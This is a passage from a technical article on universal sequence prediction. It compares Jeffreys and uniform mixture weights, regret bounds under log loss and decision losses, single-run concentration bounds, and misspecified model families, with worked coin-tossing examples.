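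The version for coins is very simple. For 100 tosses, put 6.5% of the weight on the two-headed coin, 6.5% on the two-tailed coin, and spread the other 87% according to Jeffreys. Compared with using the Jeffreys weights alone, the loss on coins in the middle rises by $\log_2\frac1{0.87} \approx 0.2$ bits, but the loss on the two extreme coins drops from 4.15 to 3.13 bits, and no coin has a larger loss than that. The average loss under these same weights is 3.07 bits, and by the redundancy–capacity theorem no predictor can have a worst case below that average. The capacity for 100 tosses is therefore about 3.1 bits, slightly more than the formula gives. For a million tosses, less than 0.1% of the weight on each extreme coin is enough. Because the amount depends on the number of tosses, the learner has to know roughly how many there will be.

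Takeuchi and Barron also give a newer correction for the boundary of a general family. The Clarke–Barron formula relies on approximating the likelihood by a bell curve around the best-fitting parameter. Near the boundary, part of this curve lies outside the allowed range and adds nothing to the mixture. Their correction factor is the share of the curve that lies inside, which is close to 1 in the interior and typically about 1/2 at the boundary.

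### Uniform on which scale?

Weights that are uniform on one scale are not uniform on another. This old objection to Laplace matters less for prediction, because on any coin whose bias is not 0 or 1, a change of scale eventually raises or lowers the total loss by a fixed number of bits, as it did for the learner with uniform weights on $\theta^{10}$.

The gaps are smaller when the weights are uniform in $\theta^2$. The density on $\theta$ is then $2\theta$, so the learner ends up $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits behind Laplace's rule on a coin with heads probability 0.1, and 0.85 bits ahead on a coin with heads probability 0.9.

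If the density $w$ is at least $1/R$ times the density $w'$ at every $\theta$, then $Q_w(z^n) \ge \frac1R Q_{w'}(z^n)$ for every sequence, however short, because the inequality holds for each term of the average. The learner who uses $w$ is therefore never more than $\log_2 R$ bits behind the learner who uses $w'$. So a change of scale that stretches some parts of the range and compresses others by bounded factors can add only a bounded number of bits to the loss.

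The factor for $\theta^2$ is unbounded near zero, where the density $2\theta$ vanishes, so the large losses are again at the edge of the parameter range. On 100 tosses without a head, uniform weights on $\theta^2$ lose 12.3 bits, compared with 6.7 for uniform weights on $\theta$.

Jeffreys weights do not have this problem, since they are the same whatever parameter we use to calculate them. If $\varphi$ is a new parameter, its Fisher information is that of $\theta$ times $(d\theta/d\varphi)^2$. The Jeffreys density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, so it changes by the factor $|d\theta/d\varphi|$, as any density does when we pass from $\theta$ to $\varphi$. For coins, the Jeffreys weights are uniform in the angle $\varphi$ with $\sin^2\varphi = \theta$. Steps of 22.5° from 0° to 90° give coins with heads probabilities of about 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 1. Stretches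 of equal length on this scale contain the same number of coins that $n$ tosses can tell apart, so a uniform distribution on it gives every distinguishable coin about the same weight. This is the continuous counterpart of uniform weights on a list of clearly different sources.

The Jeffreys weights depend on what the learner will observe, so they are not the correct expression of ignorance. If the data are the numbers of tosses needed to get each head, instead of the tosses themselves, the Fisher information for one such number is $\frac{1}{\theta^2(1-\theta)}$, and the Jeffreys weights put far more emphasis on coins that rarely land heads. The way people plan to record the tosses should not change their opinion about the coin, but it does change what a predictor has to predict, so it is reasonable for the weights to change too.

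Uniform weights can also strongly favor particular values of quantities the designer never considered. *Entropy and Inference, Revisited* makes this point about distributions over many outcomes, where roughly uniform weights concentrate the entropy in a narrow range. With 1,000 possible outcomes, a distribution drawn uniformly has an average entropy of 9.36 bits, with a standard deviation of only 0.025. Jeffreys weights constrain the entropy nearly as tightly, with an average of 8.91 bits and a standard deviation of 0.04.

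Such opinions matter when there are few observations per parameter. Suppose the source uses only ten of the 1,000 outcomes, all equally often, so its entropy is 3.3 bits per draw. Over 1,000 draws, the uniform mixture loses about 1,950 bits more than someone who knows the source, and the Jeffreys mixture loses about 1,370 more. The formula with its harmless constants applies only when the observations far outnumber the parameters.

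### Two sources, and longer lists

For a list of sources, uniform weights do not depend on a choice of scale, but they can still differ from the best weights. Shulman and Feder (2004) proved in *The uniform distribution as a universal prior* that, for two sources, equal weights give a mutual information at most 0.011 bits and at most 6% below capacity. An "outcome" in their theorem can be a whole sequence, so the bounds hold for any two sources and any number of rounds.

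They also found that equal weights lose the most when the two sources form a Z-channel, in which one source always gives the same outcome and the other gives that outcome only some of the time. An example is one toss of a coin that either never lands heads or lands heads 60% of the time. The capacity is 0.407 bits, with weights of 59% on the first coin and 41% on the second. Equal weights give 0.396 bits, and the gap of 0.011 bits is nearly the largest possible for two sources.

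The 0.011 bits is an average over the two sources. In the same example, the equal-weight mixture loses 0.51 bits when the coin is the one that never lands heads, a tenth of a bit more than the capacity. But with two sources, the equal-weight mixture is never more than one bit behind the better source on any sequence.

The best weights for two sources are never very unequal. Kumar and Manolakos (2012), in *No input symbol should occur more frequently than 1-1/e*, show that each weight lies strictly between $1/e$ and $1 - 1/e$, or about 37% and 63%. Z-channels come arbitrarily close to these limits when the second source is very hard to distinguish from the first. The paper also shows that the best weights for any finite list of sources give each source less than $1 - 1/e$.

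There is no matching lower limit for longer lists, where some of the best weights can be zero. Take a list of 100 coins, of which 98 are fair, one is two-headed and one is two-tailed. The capacity for a single toss is 1 bit, but uniform weights give a mutual information of only 0.02 bits, because the coin is almost certainly fair and the toss reveals almost nothing about which coin it is.

The remedy is to shorten the list and keep the weights equal. *Achieving near-Capacity on Large Discrete Memoryless Channels with Uniform Distributed Selected Input* (Mezghani, 2010) applies this to a radio link with many possible signals. Standard binary codes use all signals equally often, and making them favour some signals takes extra processing. It is simpler to drop signals that are too similar to others and use the rest equally often, which brings the link close to capacity. For one toss with the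 list of 100 coins, equal weights on just the two extreme coins reach the full 1 bit.

### When the weights do not add up to one

The reply that a change of scale adds a fixed number of bits is valid only if the weights have a finite total. If a parameter can be any real number, equal weights everywhere have an infinite total, and statisticians call them *improper*. Such weights can't be normalized, so the mixture is no longer a probability distribution over sequences.

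A coin can also have this problem if the designer chooses a bad scale. Gamblers and statisticians often describe a coin by its log-odds, $\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$, which runs from minus to plus infinity. Uniform weights on the log-odds correspond to a density proportional to $\frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}$, for which the added count $\beta$ is zero. The forecast is then the proportion of heads so far, which is undefined before the first toss and risks an infinite loss on the second, like the uncorrected plug-in rule.

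Limiting the log-odds to the range from $-10$ to $10$ makes the weights proper and still allows heads probabilities as low as 0.00005. This learner ends up 2.3 bits behind Laplace's rule on the fair coin and 2.3 bits ahead on the 0.01 coin. Doubling the length of the range adds only one bit to the loss on any coin well inside it, but the loss grows without limit as the range does.

The simplest family with an unbounded parameter consists of measurements that follow a bell curve with variance 1 around an unknown mean $\mu$. Suppose the learner uses uniform weights on $\mu$ from $-1{,}000$ to $1{,}000$. Over 100 measurements the redundancy is 12.2 bits, of which 8.9 come from the first measurement and 3.3 from the other 99. The range matters little after the first measurement, because that measurement shows the learner roughly where the rest will lie, even if the range is infinite.

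This suggests starting the count of losses after the first measurement. Bayes' rule still works with the improper weights, because after one measurement the posterior weights have a finite total. After $m$ measurements with average $\bar z$, the forecast for the next one is a bell curve around $\bar z$ with variance $1 + \frac1m$, where the extra $\frac1m$ allows for the uncertainty about the mean. Its expected extra loss is

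$$\tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\tfrac1m\right) \text{ bits},$$

whatever $\mu$ is. Adding this up from the second measurement to the $n$th gives exactly $\frac12\log_2 n$. (A plug-in learner who uses variance 1 loses $\frac{0.72}{m}$ bits in each round, which is 0.72 instead of 0.5 after one measurement.)

No predictor has a smaller worst-case loss from the second measurement on. Suppose $\mu$ is uniform on a very wide interval. The best predictor then behaves almost exactly like the one with improper weights, except when $\mu$ is near the ends of the interval, so its average loss approaches $\frac12\log_2 n$ as the interval widens. A predictor's worst-case loss is never below its average loss, so no predictor can have a worst case below $\frac12\log_2 n$. Liang and Barron (2002), in *Exact minimax strategies for predictive density estimation, data compression and model selection*, proved more generally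 that uniform weights on a location parameter, and on the logarithm of a scale parameter if there is one, are exactly minimax. This holds at every sample size, unlike the Jeffreys result for coins, which is only asymptotic. If the scale is also unknown, the learner needs two different measurements before the forecasts make sense.

Uniform weights can be beaten even when they are exactly minimax. When the learner predicts three or more quantities at once, each with its own unknown mean, some predictors do at least as well for every combination of means and strictly better for some. *Improved Minimax Predictive Densities Under Kullback-Leibler Loss* (2006) gives a wide class of weights with this property. They favour means close to some chosen point, and most of the gain is there. Far from that point, their predictions are almost the same as those from uniform weights, so the worst case does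 not improve. George, Liang and Xu (2012), in *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction*, trace the parallel with the papers that Charles Stein began publishing in 1956, whose estimators beat the ordinary average in the same way.

In some families, waiting for an observation or two does not help, because the capacity is infinite and every predictor has an unbounded worst case. Merhav (2026), in *Statistical Physics of Coding for the Integers*, studies sources that produce the positive integer $x$ with probability proportional to $x^{-\beta}$, where the source parameter $\beta$ must be above 1. Such power laws describe word frequencies, for example. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the typical integers become very large and the Fisher information grows like $\frac{1}{(\beta-1)^2}$. Merhav proves that if the range of $\beta$ extends all the way to 1, the minimax redundancy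 is infinite for every number of observations, so no choice of weights can make the worst case finite.

If the range of $\beta$ starts slightly above 1, the problem almost disappears, provided the weights are right. Lowering the limit from 1.1 to 1.000001 raises the second-order term of the minimax redundancy by only 1.4 nats, or 2 bits. But for $\beta$ between 1.000001 and 2, and a very long sequence, uniform weights on $\beta$ give about 16 bits more redundancy than Jeffreys weights on a source at the lower limit, because they put hardly any weight on the many distinguishable sources with $\beta$ just above 1. Uniform weights on the logarithm of $\beta - 1$ would be nearly as good as Jeffreys weights.

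### After earlier runs of the same source

A learner often has data from the same source before the loss begins to count. Bondaschi and Gastpar call the expected extra loss on a new run, after some earlier ones, the *batch regret*. As we saw, its smallest possible worst case is about $\frac12\log_2(1+\frac1r)$ bits after $r$ long runs of the same coin. Their newer results concern what to add to the counts when the learner pools the tosses from all earlier runs and keeps updating during the new one.

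Once a predictor has data from earlier runs, the added count hardly matters for a coin of moderate bias, because the choice of weights mainly affects the loss in the early rounds. On the fair coin, uniform weights lose 0.64 bits less than Jeffreys weights over the first 100 tosses, but the difference over the next 100 is less than 0.01 bits.

Coins at the edge of the parameter range remain a problem. On a coin that never lands heads, the forecast for tails after $m$ tosses is $\frac{m+\beta}{m+2\beta}$, which loses about $\frac\beta m$ nats. Over a new run that follows $r$ earlier ones, this adds up to $\beta\log_2(1+\frac1r)$ bits. With Laplace's rule, where $\beta = 1$, the loss is twice the minimax value for every $r$. It is 1 bit instead of 0.5 after one run, and 0.014 instead of 0.007 after a hundred.

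Comparing this with the interior loss of $\frac12\log_2(1+\frac1r)$ suggests $\beta = \frac12$. But with $\beta = \frac12$, the loss is slightly larger on a third kind of coin than on the other two. This kind lands heads so rarely that only a few heads appear in all the data. Raising $\beta$ a little reduces the loss on these coins and increases it on the coin that never lands heads, and the best value makes the two losses equal. Bondaschi and Gastpar prove that this value is always above $\frac12$, rises with each additional earlier run and approaches 0.5092. Krichevsky had found the same constant for predicting a single toss from a long record.

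In practice the difference between 0.5 and 0.5092 is negligible. With the best $\beta$, the worst-case batch regret is $\beta\log_2(1+\frac1r)$, at most 2% above the minimax value. No constant $\beta$ removes the remaining excess, but a rule by Dietrich Braess and Thomas Sauer removes it in the limit by letting the added count depend on how often the outcome has already occurred.

For sources with memory, it also matters which parameters can be learned from the earlier runs. Bondaschi and Gastpar analyse two-state Markov chains, such as sequences of wet and dry days, with transition probabilities that are not too close to 0 or 1. Each of the two unknown transition probabilities adds $\frac{1}{2r}$ nats to the minimax batch regret for large $r$, or 0.007 bits after a hundred runs. If the probability that a run starts wet is a separate unknown, it adds another $\frac{1}{2r}$, however long the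 runs are, because each earlier run has only one starting day.

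## Does the guarantee hold for other losses, and on a single run?

The guarantees so far concern log loss, which suits data compression. But people usually want forecasts to help them make decisions, and then the loss depends on the decision. They also get only one sequence, while redundancy is an average over all the sequences the source could have produced.

### From forecasts to decisions

Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives the example of choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella has a loss of 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one, and the sunglasses have a loss of 0 on a sunny day and 1 on a rainy one. The umbrella is the better choice when the chance of rain is above 1/8. If the true chance is 40% and the learner's forecast is 30%, the learner still takes the umbrella, so the error adds no loss. If the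 true chance is 20% and the forecast is 10%, the learner takes the sunglasses and has an expected loss of 0.20 instead of 0.14.

In general, let $\ell(b,z)$ be the loss from action $b$ when the outcome is $z$, and suppose it always lies between 0 and $L$. In each round the learner takes the action with the smallest expected loss under the forecast $q$ that $Q$ gives for the next outcome. Someone who knows the true probabilities $p$ takes the best action under $p$, which we call $b^*$. The learner's expected excess loss in that round is

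$$\sum_z p(z)\,[\ell(b,z)-\ell(b^*,z)] \;\le\; \sum_z (p(z)-q(z))\,[\ell(b,z)-\ell(b^*,z)] \;\le\; L\sum_z |p(z)-q(z)|.$$

The first step subtracts the average of the bracket under $q$, which is zero or negative because $b$ is the best action under $q$. The second step holds because the bracket lies between $-L$ and $L$. The last sum is twice the *variation distance* between $p$ and $q$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event.

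Pinsker's inequality states that $\sum_z|p(z)-q(z)| \le \sqrt{2d}$, where $d$ is the divergence of $q$ from $p$ in nats. (One bit is 0.693 nats.) The square root is concave, so averaging over $n$ rounds and over sequences gives

$$\text{expected regret per round} \;\le\; L\sqrt{\frac{2D}{n}},$$

where $D$ is the redundancy in nats. This is Merhav and Feder's bound. If the redundancy grows more slowly than $n$, the regret per round tends to zero for every bounded loss. The learner can choose the weights before knowing what the forecasts are for, and the same mixture serves the traveller with the umbrella and a farmer deciding when to harvest.

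Frey and colleagues restate the bound with half this constant, as $L\sqrt{D/(2n)}$, which is too small. Suppose there is one round and the outcome is certain, but the learner gives it probability 0.499. The learner then guesses the other outcome and makes one mistake that an informed forecaster avoids. The divergence is 0.695 nats, so the halved bound allows 0.59 mistakes and the full one allows 1.18. The inequality they prove in their appendix has the larger constant, as do their single-run results.

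### A coin with heads probability 0.6

Suppose the learner guesses each toss of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, and the loss is the number of wrong guesses, so $L = 1$. With uniform weights and 1,000 tosses, the redundancy is 3.97 bits, or 2.75 nats. The bound on the learner's extra expected loss is $\sqrt{2\times 2.75/1000} \approx 0.074$ per toss. Someone who knows the coin's bias always guesses heads and expects 400 mistakes, so the learner should expect at most about 474.

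The learner expects about 402.5 mistakes. Under uniform weights it guesses whichever side has come up more often so far, and we can let it flip a fair coin when the counts are equal. A guess of tails is wrong with probability 0.6, compared with 0.4 for heads, so each guess of tails adds 0.2 expected mistakes. The lead of heads over tails is a random walk that drifts upwards. On average it spends ten rounds below zero and five at zero, however long the game is, so the learner guesses tails about 12.5 times and makes 2.5 extra mistakes. For any coin with $\theta > \frac12$, the same calculation gives $\frac{1}{2(2\theta-1)}$ extra mistakes in an endless game.

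The bound is so much larger because Pinsker's inequality measures how wrong the forecast is, while the learner loses only if the forecast is on the wrong side of ½. After a few hundred tosses, the forecast for this coin is still off by a few hundredths, but it is almost never below ½.

Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, proved a bound that takes into account how hard the source is to predict. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and $\Lambda$ is the expected total loss of the informed forecaster, the learner's expected total regret is at most

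$$D + \sqrt{4\Lambda D + D^2}.$$

For 1,000 tosses and uniform weights, the bounds and the actual regret compare as follows:

| Heads probability | Merhav and Feder's bound (mistakes) | Hutter's bound (mistakes) | Actual expected regret (mistakes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 74 | 75 | 8.4 |
| 0.6 | 74 | 69 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 77 | 52 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 84 | 30 | 0.6 |

Hutter's bound is much tighter when the informed forecaster rarely loses. For long games, it is tighter than the other bound whenever that forecaster's average loss is below ½.

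The 0.52 coin is close to the worst one for a game of this length. A coin closer to ½ takes longer to identify, but a wrong guess about which side it favors adds less to the expected number of mistakes. For a game of $n$ tosses, the worst coin leads to about $0.265\sqrt n$ extra mistakes, so the regret per toss can be of order $1/\sqrt n$, though the worst coin is different for each $n$.

### Sources that never surprise

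If the source is deterministic, the informed forecaster has zero loss and Hutter's bound is $2D$, which for a list of candidates does not grow with $n$. A direct argument gives a better bound. Whenever the learner guesses wrongly, the mixture gave the true outcome a probability of at most ½, so its log loss in that round was at least 1 bit. Its total log loss on a deterministic source is at most $\log_2\frac1w$, and so is the number of mistakes. With uniform weights on a million deterministic sources, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes in total. No method can improve on $\log_2 M$ in general, because if the list contains every binary string of length $n$, one of them makes all $n = \log_2 M$ guesses wrong.

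A similar result holds for random sources with two outcomes if the true probability always differs from ½ by at least some $\varepsilon > 0$. Let $a$ be the difference in the current round. If the learner and the informed forecaster guess differently, the mixture's forecast and the true probability are on opposite sides of ½, so they differ by at least $a$. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence in that round is then at least $2a^2$ nats. The expected excess loss is $2a$, which is at most the divergence divided by $a$. Since $a \ge \varepsilon$, the total regret over all rounds is at most $D/\varepsilon$. Hutter has a similar bound with $\varepsilon^2$ in place of $\varepsilon$. For a list of candidates, both bounds are finite even if the game never ends.

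Hutter's example of a game of chance shows how much the choice of bound matters. A dealer has two dice, one with four white faces and two black, the other with four black and two white, and picks one for each throw by a fixed rule. A player stakes $3 on a colour and gets back $5 if it comes up. Someone who knows the rule wins two times in three and makes about 33 cents per throw on average. If the player knows only that the dealer uses one of 1,000 rules, and gives them equal weights, Merhav and Feder's bound guarantees an expected profit after about 3,110 throws, Hutter's after about 2,280, and the last argument, with $\varepsilon = \frac16$, after about 620.

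### When the general bound is nearly exact

Hutter also gives a family on which the learner does as badly as the general bound allows. In every round the outcome is 1 with probability 0.6 or 0.4, and the choice between the two is separate for each round. For 1,000 rounds this makes $2^{1000}$ sources. Under uniform weights the forecast is always ½, because earlier rounds reveal nothing about later ones. If the learner breaks ties by always guessing 0, then on the source that always favours 1 it makes 200 more mistakes than the informed forecaster. Merhav and Feder's bound is 201. (The halved bound would be 100.)

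Better weights would not help much. Averaged over all the sources in the family, any predictor is wrong in half the rounds, so on at least one source its expected number of mistakes is 500 or more, against 400 for someone who knows the source. The rounds are independent, as they are for a coin, but this family has a new unknown in every round, while the coin has only one.

### Losses that change smoothly

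Squared error behaves more like log loss. If the learner guesses a number $y$ and its loss is $(z-y)^2$, where the outcome $z$ is 0 or 1, the best guess is the forecast probability of a 1. The expected excess loss is $(p-q)^2$, which Pinsker's inequality limits to half the divergence. For the 0.6 coin, the total regret over 1,000 tosses is therefore at most 1.4, compared with an expected loss of 240 for someone who knows the coin's bias. Small forecast errors add very little loss because the best guess changes smoothly with the forecast. Merhav and Feder note that for some linear predictors under squared error, the regret per round falls like $\frac{\log n}{n}$, much faster than the $\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}$ of their general bound.

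Under log loss, no predictor can be much better than the mixture on more than a small share of the sources. But when the loss counts mistakes, a learner who always guesses heads has no regret on any coin with $\theta > \frac12$, which is half of them. Merhav and Feder use this example to show that no lower bound of the earlier kind can hold for every loss. The always-heads learner does have regret on the other coins. For example, it makes 200 extra mistakes on average over 1,000 tosses of a coin with $\theta = 0.4$.

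Even for other losses, no rival can do at least as well as the mixture on every source and better on some. By definition, the mixture's actions minimize the expected loss averaged over the sources with weights $w$, and a rival that was never worse and sometimes better would have a smaller average. Hutter calls this property Pareto optimality and proves it for any bounded loss and any positive weights.

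### One run instead of the average

Under log loss, a mixture over a list is never more than $\log_2\frac1w$ bits behind the true source on any sequence, where $w$ is the weight the mixture gives that source. Under a bounded loss, the gap on a single run depends more on chance. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and the learner guesses tails while a forecaster who knows the bias guesses heads. On that toss, the learner falls one mistake behind with probability 0.6 and moves one ahead with probability 0.4.

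Frey and colleagues bound the regret on a single run by first subtracting from each round's regret the most that its forecast error could add on average, which is $2L$ times the variation distance in that round. The remainder is bounded in each round, and its expected value is at most zero whatever happened before. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the sum of these remainders is unlikely to exceed a multiple of $\sqrt n$.

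The remaining problem is that the forecasts may be worse than average on this particular run. By Markov's inequality, the divergences of the forecasts on a run add up to more than $D/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Together the two steps show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret per round is below

$$2L\sqrt{\frac{D}{n\delta}} + 2L\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For the 0.6 coin and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.64 after 1,000 tosses and 0.081 after 100,000. The first value is too large to be useful, because always guessing tails gives an expected regret of only 0.2 per toss. Under the second, the learner could still make about 8,100 extra mistakes.

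For this coin we can also calculate the regret on a single run exactly. Suppose the learner guesses heads when the counts are equal. Each time tails takes the lead and heads catches up, the learner falls exactly one more mistake behind the informed forecaster. The chance that this happens $k$ times or more in an endless game is $(2/3)^k$. In about 96% of runs, the learner is therefore never more than seven mistakes behind, however long the run.

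### Why the square root of δ cannot go

The factor $1/\sqrt\delta$ grows quickly as we ask for more certainty. Frey and colleagues prove that no smaller power of $1/\delta$ is possible without further assumptions. Their construction has three outcomes, 0, 1 and 2. The learner's $Q$ treats the rounds as independent and gives 0 a small probability, 2 a probability of 1/8, and 1 the rest. The true source $P$ is the same unless the first outcome is 0, in which case every later outcome is 2.

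Suppose a first outcome of 0 has probability 1/100. In 99 runs out of 100, the learner and the informed forecaster make the same guesses and the regret is zero. In the remaining run, the learner guesses 1 in every round and is wrong in every round after the first, while the informed forecaster guesses 2 and is right. Averaged over runs, the regret is about 0.01 per round, but in 1% of runs it is nearly 1 per round.

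However, the $Q$ in this construction is a fixed distribution. It gives the next 2 a probability of 1/8 no matter how many 2s came before, so its divergence from $P$ grows in proportion to $n$. Now consider a mixture that gives $P$ a weight of 1/1,000 and the learner's original distribution the rest. After a first 0, each 2 makes $P$ eight times more likely relative to the original distribution, and the learner switches to guessing 2 after four mistakes. The theorem applies to predictors in general, so a better result may hold for mixtures.

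### A logarithm instead

For mixtures the dependence on $\delta$ can be logarithmic. The main ingredient is a 2007 theorem by Marcus Hutter and Andrei Muchnik, which Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, describe as essentially unimprovable. It measures the forecast error in each round by the *squared Hellinger distance*,

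$$h = \sum_z \left(\sqrt{p(z)}-\sqrt{q(z)}\right)^2.$$

Consider the ratio $\sqrt{q(z)/p(z)}$ for the outcome that occurs. Its expected value under $p$ is

$$\sum_z \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} = 1 - \tfrac h2 \le e^{-h/2}.$$

If we multiply the ratio by $e^{h/2}$, its expected value is at most 1, whatever happened earlier. The product of these terms over all the rounds also has an expected value of at most 1, and it equals

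$$\sqrt{\frac{Q(z^n)}{P(z^n)}}\;\exp\!\left(\tfrac12\sum_t h_t\right).$$

By Markov's inequality this product is below $1/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Since $Q(z^n)\ge w\,P(z^n)$ on every sequence, the square root is at least $\sqrt w$. Rearranging gives

$$\sum_t h_t \le \ln\frac1w + 2\ln\frac1\delta.$$

This proof also uses Markov's inequality, but applies it to an exponential of the total error, and taking the logarithm afterwards turns $1/\delta$ into $\ln\frac1\delta$.

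The variation distance is at most $\sqrt h$, so we can put this result into the first step of Frey and colleagues' proof. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret per round is then below

$$2L\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac1w + 2\ln\frac2\delta}{n}} + 2L\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Neither paper combines the two results. Frey and colleagues name a logarithmic bound under extra assumptions as a goal for future work. Assuming that the mixture gives the true source a positive weight is enough for such a bound.

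With uniform weights on all coins no single coin has positive weight, but Laplace's mixture gives every sequence at least $\frac{1}{n+1}$ of the probability that any coin gives it, so the proof works with $n+1$ in place of $\frac1w$. For the 0.6 coin and 100,000 tosses, the two bounds on the regret per toss are:

| Chance that the bound fails | Bound with $1/\sqrt\delta$ | Bound with $\ln(1/\delta)$ |
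|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.081 | 0.045 |
| 0.1% | 0.47 | 0.057 |
| 0.01% | more than 1 | 0.064 |

Both are still far above the seven mistakes given by the exact calculation, because they use the same general inequality between forecast error and loss.

The proof depends on the Hellinger distance instead of the divergence. Suppose a fair coin and a two-headed coin have equal weights, and the fair coin is the true one. The expected sum of the divergences over all rounds is at most 1 bit. But one time in 1,024 the run starts with ten heads, and the mixture becomes almost certain that the coin is two-headed. The divergences of the first eleven forecasts add up to about 24 bits. The squared Hellinger distance is at most 0.59 in any of these rounds, because it stays bounded even when the mixture gives tails almost no probability. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the sum of the divergences on a single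 run is at most $e\,\ln\frac6\delta\left(\ln\frac2\delta+\ln\frac1w\right)$ nats. They use a fair coin and a two-headed one to show that the product of logarithms in this bound is unavoidable.

### A simulation

Frey and colleagues also tested a mixture on data simulated from a Markov chain with two outcomes and a memory of three rounds. The learner put uniform weights on all such chains, each of which has eight parameters, and its loss was the number of wrong guesses. Across 4,000 runs, the average regret per round and its upper quantiles both came close to zero as the sequences got longer, though the quantiles did so considerably more slowly.

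The authors see this as what their theory predicts. But the mixture contains the true source here, so the slower fall of the quantiles is not evidence for the factor $1/\sqrt\delta$. Each of the eight contexts is in effect a separate coin, and the regret of the chain is the sum of theirs. If every context had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the learner would expect about 20 extra mistakes in an endless game, and an unlucky run would have more. (The authors approximated the forecasts by random sampling, but for this family Laplace's rule in each context gives them exactly.)

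### Can the learner tell how good the forecasts are?

These bounds limit how often the forecasts are bad, but they don't show when the bad forecasts occur. The learner cannot measure the error without knowing $P$, but Lattimore and colleagues construct an estimate that it can calculate. For a finite list with uniform weights, the learner rules out every source whose posterior weight has ever fallen below $\delta$ times its initial weight. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true source is never ruled out. In that case, the error is at most the largest distance between the mixture's forecast and that of any remaining source.

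In the earlier example of the 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 coins, if $\delta = 0.05$, the learner rules out a coin when its weight falls below 0.017. After heads, heads, tails, heads, the weights are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.60, so all three coins remain. The forecast of heads is 0.67, which could differ from the true probability by as much as 0.47. If the next toss is heads, the weight of the 0.2 coin falls to 0.011 and the learner rules it out. The forecast is then 0.71, and the error is at most 0.21 unless the learner has ruled out the true coin.

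A learner with such an estimate can decline to forecast when the possible error is too large. If it accepts a squared Hellinger distance of up to $\varepsilon$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it declines in at most order $\frac M\varepsilon\ln\frac M\delta$ rounds, where $M$ is the number of sources. This bound grows slightly faster than $M$, although the total forecast error grows only with $\ln M$. In the worst case, only one source differs from the mixture in each round, and the learner has to rule out the sources one at a time.

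## What if the true distribution is not in the family?

The guarantees for decisions need a mixture whose divergence from the true source grows more slowly than $n$. Mixtures usually have this property when the family contains the true source, but often it does not. Nobody believes that English text comes from a Markov chain with a memory of two letters, or that measurement errors follow an exact bell curve. Statisticians call a family that does not contain the true source *misspecified*, and a mixture over such a family keeps only some of its guarantees.

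### Two coins and a third

Suppose the family consists of two coins with heads probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 and equal weights, but the true coin has heads probability 0.6. The $\log_2\frac1w$ bound holds on every sequence, whatever generated it, so the mixture is never more than one bit behind the better of the two coins. To compare it with someone who knows the true coin, split the divergence into two parts:

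$$D(P\|Q) = D(P\|P_\theta) + \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\log_2\frac{P_\theta(z^n)}{Q(z^n)}\right].$$

The second part is at most $\log_2\frac{1}{w(\theta)}$. If the rounds are independent and identically distributed, the first part is $n$ times the divergence in a single round. The *closest member* $\theta^*$ is the one with the smallest such divergence. Here the 0.8 coin is 0.151 bits per toss from the truth and the 0.2 coin is 0.551 bits, so $\theta^* = 0.8$. The expected losses over 1,000 tosses are:

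| Forecaster | Expected loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| Knows the 0.6 coin | 971 |
| Always forecasts 1/2 | 1,000 |
| Always uses the 0.8 coin | 1,122 |
| Mixture of the two coins | 1,123 |
| Always uses the 0.2 coin | 1,522 |

The mixture is one bit behind the closest member and 152 bits behind the truth. More data won't close the gap to the truth, which grows by 0.151 bits per toss. Better weights won't close it either, because $Q(z^n)$ is a weighted average of the two coins' probabilities and so never exceeds the larger one. A learner who blended the two forecasts with fixed weights of 1/3 and 2/3 would forecast 0.6 on every toss, but the mixture's weights soon concentrate on the 0.8 coin.

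### How much does the set of possible truths matter?

The learner cannot match a source that is far from every member of the family, so a fairer measure is the *misspecified regret*, the learner's expected loss minus that of the closest member. *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification* (Feder and Polyanskiy, 2021) studies the smallest worst-case misspecified regret a learner can achieve when the true source may come from a set $\Phi$ much larger than the family. This regret is at least the capacity $C(n)$, its value when $\Phi$ is the family itself.

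As before, we can treat the problem as a game in which nature announces weights $\pi$, now over all the sources in $\Phi$. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, give the smallest possible worst case as

$$\max_\pi \left( I_\pi - \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[D(P\|P_{\theta^*})\big] \right).$$

The first term is the information the data give about the source, as in the redundancy–capacity theorem. The second is a penalty for choosing sources far from the family. Typically, the information grows like $\log n$, but the penalty for any fixed source outside the family grows in proportion to $n$.

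Suppose the family contains the coins with heads probability from 0.25 to 0.75, and the true coin can have any heads probability from 0 to 1. Whatever weights we put on the possible true coins, 1,000 tosses give at most about 4.6 bits of information about which coin it is. A coin with heads probability 0.8 has a penalty of about 10 bits for lying outside the family, so the worst-case weights are almost entirely on the family and the coins just outside it. Feder and Polyanskiy prove more generally that if the capacity of $\Phi$, the set of possible true distributions, grows more slowly than $n$, the worst-case misspecified regret is at most the capacity of a slightly enlarged family, plus a term that vanishes as $n$ grows.

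Vituri and Feder calculated the effect for these coins when the learner has to forecast only one toss after seeing all the earlier ones. These are the smallest possible worst-case regrets, in thousandths of a bit:

| Family | Possible true coins | Forecasting toss 100 | Forecasting toss 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 6.28 | 0.707 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0 to 1 | 6.30 | 0.708 |
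| Slightly wider | The same slightly wider range | 6.62 | 0.710 |

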